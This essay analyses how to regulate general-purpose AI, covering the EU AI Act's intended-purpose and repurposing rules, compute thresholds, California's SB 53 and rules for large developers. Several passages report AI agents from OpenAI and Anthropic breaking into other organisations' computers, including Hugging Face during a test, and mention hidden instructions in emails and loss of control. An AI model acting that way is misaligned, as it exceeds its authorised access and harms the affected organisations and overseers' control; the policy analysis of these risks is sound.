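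The EU regulates medical devices by their intended purpose, and its AI Act extends this approach to AI systems. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. Software for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk because of its purpose, whatever technique it uses.

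The provider of a general model can't list all its uses. A declared purpose such as "answering questions and writing text" gives a tester no specific conditions to test, and a narrower one, such as "customer service", covers few of the model's possible uses. The AI Act's rules on modified systems are also hard to apply to general models, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The rules compare the new version with one that the provider has already assessed for a stated purpose, and general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment.

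The drafters of the EU AI Act had narrowly defined uses in mind and had to fit general models in later. According to Aspen Digital, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all such models, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred a code of conduct because it feared for young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law has similar tiers.

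### Police tools built on general models

Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to show what goes wrong when organisations test general models as if they were single-task tools. Their paper, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, is a preprint from the University of Leeds and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Police forces have used narrow AI for years, such as tools that compare faces or estimate whether someone will reoffend. The developer of a reoffending tool has to define the task and collect past cases with known outcomes before training it, and testers can use similar cases to check the results. If they test it on 500 people from each of two ethnic groups, none of whom reoffended, and it wrongly flags 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, the force can reject the tool or ask for a better one.

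Now suppose the force buys a product that summarises reports about children at risk. The vendor sells it only for that job, but it runs on a general language model. Two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence, and a bad one can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. Bias is also harder to measure. The model might describe people from one group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed", and someone would have to read many summaries closely to notice.

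Explanations are also less useful for language models than for risk scores. With a risk score, engineers can change one input at a time, such as the number of previous convictions, and see how the score changes. A language model can write a fluent justification for its summary, but studies that Relins and Birks cite found that these justifications often don't reflect what determined the answer. An officer who approves the summary can't rely on how well the model justifies it, so making that officer accountable achieves less than it seems to.

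Relins and Birks conclude that these properties carry over to every product built on the model, even those that look narrow. As they put it, "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". They would treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general model does even one step in the chain, such as pulling names out of a report for another program.

They also doubt the two safeguards that police guidance relies on most. Expert evaluation requires agreed criteria and past findings, which they say don't exist for general models. Human review is supposed to catch mistakes, but an officer can verify a summary only by reading the report and working out what matters in it, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

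The argument is strongest for tools that write prose. If the force used the same model only to sort emails into twelve folders, it could count the errors as it would for a classifier. Accuracy is therefore measurable in some products built on general models. The force would still have reasons for caution, because the vendor might replace the model and a sender might hide instructions in an email.

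The dilemma about human review is also less strict than it sounds. Checking can take less time than writing, especially if each sentence of a summary links to a passage in the report. The force could also have experts review a random sample of 200 summaries. If ten contained serious errors, the true rate would probably be between 2 and 9 per cent. That would help the force decide whether to use the tool, although it wouldn't catch errors in later summaries.

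Relins and Birks make four recommendations, each of which depends on the ones before it:

- Guidance should say which of its provisions apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI.
- Police forces should prefer a narrow tool where one is feasible, and otherwise record why it is not.
- Forces should pause operational use of general models until researchers have methods and findings for specific police tasks.
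- An independent body should decide when that evidence is sufficient. It would publish its methods, require new tests when a model changes, and have the power to suspend a tool.

The preference for narrow tools is the most direct answer proposed to premise 1, since organisations would less often use a general model for a single task. It is harder to tell whether the pause would protect more people than it harmed, because officers also make mistakes in summaries and Relins and Birks don't say how often.

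They also question the common practice of reserving strict rules for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs help. The AI Act similarly sorts systems by use, so it faces the same difficulty.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The Act regulates models and systems separately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) sets out the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition applies however the provider places the model on the market, so a general-purpose model sold only for customer service would still be general-purpose in law. The Act agrees with premise 2 on this point.

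Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

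By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. Each model in the *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so its training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/440 of the threshold. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

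Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* traces the test to Commission guidance of July 2025, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold as one third of the computation used to train the original model. For the larger model above, that is 6 × 10^24 operations. If the furniture shop fine-tuned that model on 10 million tokens, it would use about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold, so it would not become a provider under this test.

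Regulating modifications only above a computation threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. In the experiments that fine-tuned models on insecure code, a small amount of computation changed the models' behavior well beyond coding.

### A general assistant becomes a hiring tool

Suppose the furniture shop has opened stores across the EU and receives 3,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. It already licenses a general assistant for its office staff. A manager spends an afternoon writing a template that gives the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs and asks for a ranked shortlist with reasons. Nobody has changed the model's weights.

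CERRE analyses almost the same case. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop therefore has much the same duties as a company that sells recruitment software, and it also has the duties of a deployer because it uses the tool.

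| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary; further duties for systemic risk | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Original provider of the assistant | Give the shop documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
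| The shop, as provider of the hiring tool | Manage risks, check data, test accuracy, keep logs, design for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment and register the tool | From 2 December 2027 |
| The shop, as deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and inform workers and applicants | From 2 December 2027 |

The original provider can avoid its duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore have legal effect even if the manager's template still works. Without this exception, the original provider of a general assistant might have to support thousands of uses it never planned. But the exception also lets it withhold information from the companies that need it most. A separate paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exception, requires the provider of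 a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. It is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together when the original provider has forbidden the use.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The new date for uses such as employment and education is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, the duties apply from August 2028. Discrimination and data-protection law already apply to the shop.

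The Act also has a grace period for systems already in use. If the shop launches its hiring tool in March 2027, most of the new duties will not apply until someone significantly changes the tool's design. The shop's supplier may replace the underlying model with a newer one several times a year, and lawyers could well argue about whether that counts as a significant design change.

Ordinary office work is harder to classify than the manager's template. CERRE describes human-resources staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If this use counts as changing the assistant's purpose, many companies will become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. If it doesn't, a company could let an assistant do most of the sifting and avoid a provider's duties because a person produces the final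 ranking. Because this function creep happens in small steps, the law has to set the point at which the assistant's purpose has changed.

CERRE also considers an assistant that can plan and use tools. It might start sorting job applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, even though nobody had deployed it for hiring. Article 25 doesn't fit this case well because it assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

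### How the EU has used its powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

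The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises model providers, while national authorities supervise most systems that other companies build on those models. The hiring tool and the model inside it would therefore usually have different regulators.

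In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers.

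These inquiries are about what happened inside a developer, before any customer chose a use. Nobody can yet say how well Article 25 handles repurposing, because the duties it transfers don't apply until the end of 2027.

### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules should normally address what people do with AI and the consequences. A single model can help screen tenants, write children's stories and draft contracts. These uses raise different concerns, such as discrimination, unsuitable content and breaches of confidentiality. They share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, which have little to do with any of those harms. A rule written for the model therefore applies to many uses but does little to address the particular harms of each.

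Technical rules also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues describe how EU legislation on genetically modified crops focused on one laboratory technique, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar crops with comparable or greater risks. An AI developer could likewise redesign its training to stay under a limit on computation. By contrast, a rule against discriminatory hiring applies regardless of how the employer's software works.

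*AI regulation is coming to your state*, from the US think tank FREOPP, supports regulating AI by use, arguing that existing law already covers most AI harms worth worrying about. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that lawmakers would need to foresee every use. Its example is a model that can infer emotions from a face, which it says is illegal in the EU but should be as lawful for software as for a person. It prefers rules about conduct, such as fraud, that apply whatever tool people use. The example overstates the EU's ban, which covers emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. But the objection still applies to any fixed list of high-risk uses.

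Regulators also need to know how AI is being used. Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general purpose AI* points out that only the developers have the data for a broad picture of this use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some statistics, but neither company has to use categories that would help a regulator find misuse. Rules about uses may therefore work better if developers must report those uses.

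Use-based rules answer premise 4 for people who obey the law. If the shop repurposes its assistant, it takes on new duties, and these are the same even if the model comes from an obscure developer abroad. Such rules also make premise 1 less worrying, because a general model used for hiring has to meet the standard for hiring tools. They do nothing about abilities that remain in the model (premise 2) or appear through training in another domain (premise 3). They apply to everyone who has the capability (premise 5) but deter only those who fear being caught, and an espionage group is already breaking the law.

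Wang and colleagues accept that some risks need technical rules. They would allow such rules when regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They mention nuclear safety, where waiting for the harm would be absurd, and see possible parallels in AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. These exceptions bring their position closer to the case for model rules than their general principle suggests.

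The EU's newest ban mixes the two approaches. Since 2 December 2026 companies may not offer AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The ban targets one function, whatever model performs it. On the same day, under a different law, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. Governments can make these apps harder to find this way even if they can't change every image model.

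### The case for regulating models above a threshold

Some abilities, such as helping someone start an epidemic, are so dangerous that the law has to apply before anyone uses them, and the model is the one thing that all the possible uses share. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and computation is easy to measure, so if the rules apply above a set amount of training computation, developers can know in advance whether they are covered. The rules can then require tests for abilities that nobody advertised. Such tests would have found Mythos Preview's hacking skill whatever product Anthropic had planned to sell.

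California's legislature has twice passed bills that regulate models according to how much computation went into training them. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether such a model could cause or enable critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it considered size and cost instead of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, but mostly requires disclosure. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within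 15 days.

A threshold's main weakness is that computation predicts ability less well as training methods improve. Kimi K2.5 may have needed only an eleventh as many operations as GPT-5. If a leading model took 8 × 10^25 operations, a rival with the same advantage would take about 7 × 10^24 and stay below the European threshold. Narrow models, such as the drug-discovery program that proposed nerve agents, can also fall outside the rule.

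Wang and colleagues also worry that a threshold will catch harmless systems, such as large climate models. A law can avoid this by requiring that a model be general-purpose as well as exceed a computation threshold, as the EU and California both do. Others object that a threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. The Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models, but only after someone has identified them as dangerous.

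Their more serious objection is that nobody can assess harm by testing a model alone, because harm depends on who uses it and how. This is convincing for discrimination in hiring but less so for hacking. AISI can use its simulated networks to identify a model that needs safeguards before its release, even though it can't use them to predict how many firms will suffer attacks.

Model rules address premises 2 and 3, because the tests cover the model's abilities wherever they came from. They can also limit premise 5 by setting conditions before a developer publishes the weights. They don't directly affect how often firms choose general models, and they leave repurposing to other laws once a model has passed its tests. A developer below the threshold, or beyond the regulator's reach, can supply the same capability without any tests.

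### The case for regulating large developers

The third approach is to regulate the company. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper weighs rules for models and rules for uses, with SB 1047 and a Texas bill, HB 1709, as examples, and proposes regulating frontier developers as organisations instead. It doesn't settle how strict the requirements should be. It says they could cover, among other things, how a company handles new algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its internal safety systems.

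Much of the danger arises before a model becomes a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a thief could copy a model before its release. Rules that begin when a company puts a model on the market are hard to apply to either event, as the argument over the AI Act shows. Rules for the developer can cover its security, its internal use of models and its response to accidents. They also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model when a company releases frequent updates or trains several versions from the same base, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

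California's SB 53 attaches some rules to the developer. A developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of the model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

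These laws are fairly mild. California lets developers write their own plans, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent. SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

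A developer's size is also an imperfect guide to the danger its models pose. A company could train a model above the computation threshold with investors' money, sell nothing and stay below California's revenue threshold. Supporters can reply that the revenue test keeps universities and start-ups out of a system designed for large firms, and that smaller frontier developers still have some duties under the computation threshold. A government could also base the test on AI research spending instead of revenue, which would cover a well-funded company with no product.

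The state laws may not last. FREOPP reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The House had earlier passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed it.

Regulating developers addresses premises 2 and 3 earlier than model tests do, since a company can look for dangerous abilities during training and restrict its own staff's access. Better security also closes the theft route in premise 5. But these rules still let firms choose general models for single tasks, and they do little about repurposing unless the developer must also monitor its customers. They also apply only to the regulated company, so smaller or foreign rivals can develop the same ability without these duties.

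### Capability from a developer outside the rules

All three approaches have trouble with an open-weight model whose developer ignores the rules. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so the problem arises soon after each advance. The EU has some influence over foreign developers because its rules cover any general-purpose model placed on the EU market. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the supplier of a general-purpose model and the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model is open-source. This would give the furniture shop a reason to avoid a developer that won't answer its questions, but it wouldn't deter a criminal who downloads the weights.

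Wang and colleagues suggest looking beyond AI to the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. Someone who wants to release a disease has to form the plan, find or design the genetic sequence, turn it into a living organism, grow and test it, and spread it. A regulator would list what makes each step difficult, find out which existing laws depend on those difficulties, and ask whether AI removes them. A language model can shorten the reading and planning but can't supply the biological materials or the laboratory. A government can therefore require suppliers to screen orders and can check laboratories' security, and these controls work whichever model the person used. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might weaken even these controls by finding ways to make a weapon from unmonitored materials.

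Hacking has far fewer physical steps. An attacker needs a model, a computer to run it on and a target with an unrepaired flaw. Governments could require cloud companies to check who rents the most powerful chips, although an attacker might rent them in another country. Regulators can more easily get the flaw fixed, because the company that owns the software, or the hospital that runs it, is usually within their jurisdiction even when the model's developer is not. A law that made these organizations install security updates within two weeks would reduce the danger from any model, including one whose developer does not follow the AI Act.
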